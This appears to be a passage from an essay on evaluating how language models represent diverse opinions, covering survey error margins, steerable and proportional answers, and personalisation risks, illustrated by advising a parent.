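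A more serious difficulty is that the survey's shares of opinion may be uncertain. If 25 people from a small group answer a question and split about evenly, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 people. A model could miss the recorded shares by 15 points and still be closer than the survey to the group's actual shares. Statisticians can make such estimates more stable by using data from similar groups, but this may make the small group look more like those groups than it is. Surveying more people is better if the evaluator can afford it. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the number of respondents and not rank models on differences smaller than the margin of error.

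For a known community, such as a forum that wants help with moderation, a steerable model or a simulated jury fits better. The community can say which rules or members should count, and developers can test the model against the community's past decisions. Using those decisions instead of a label such as "conservative forum" also lowers the risk of stereotyping. Prejudice matters more here than in a simulation because the model acts on the views it reproduces. Santurkar and colleagues warn that close agreement with a group isn't always desirable, and describe OpinionQA as a way to examine models, not a benchmark to maximise.

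Sorensen and colleagues suggest allowing only reasonable answers or acceptable perspectives. If a developer ruled out "yes" to the message question, the remaining answers would have shares of 56% and 44%. This may be defensible, but the shares would no longer describe the 100 people, and the developer would have to justify the exclusion.

Proportional answers are a poor way to advise one person. If a chatbot gave each answer to the message question as often as survey respondents did, two parents in identical circumstances would get different advice 64% of the time, purely by chance. This could be defended as better for society than telling every parent "never", since it preserves variety and gives minority views a hearing. But that variety helps a worried parent only if the reply mentions it. A chatbot can preserve it more usefully by telling each parent how opinion divides and then helping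 with the particular case.

Steering is more useful here, because a parent's own values are relevant to what they should do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because a system that predicts one user's preferences well may still not represent anyone else's.

Personalisation can also confirm what users already believe. Santurkar and colleagues mention echo chambers as a possible side effect of steering, and PluralEval found that models covered fewer views once a user had stated a belief. Users can also steer a model away from their own opinions. For example, a strict parent can ask how a more permissive parent or the teenager would see the situation. But the user has to think of asking, so a good adviser might offer the other view unprompted. An evaluator can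 test for the problem by giving a model the same case on behalf of parents with different values. The advice may reasonably change, but the model should describe the risks to the child in the same way.
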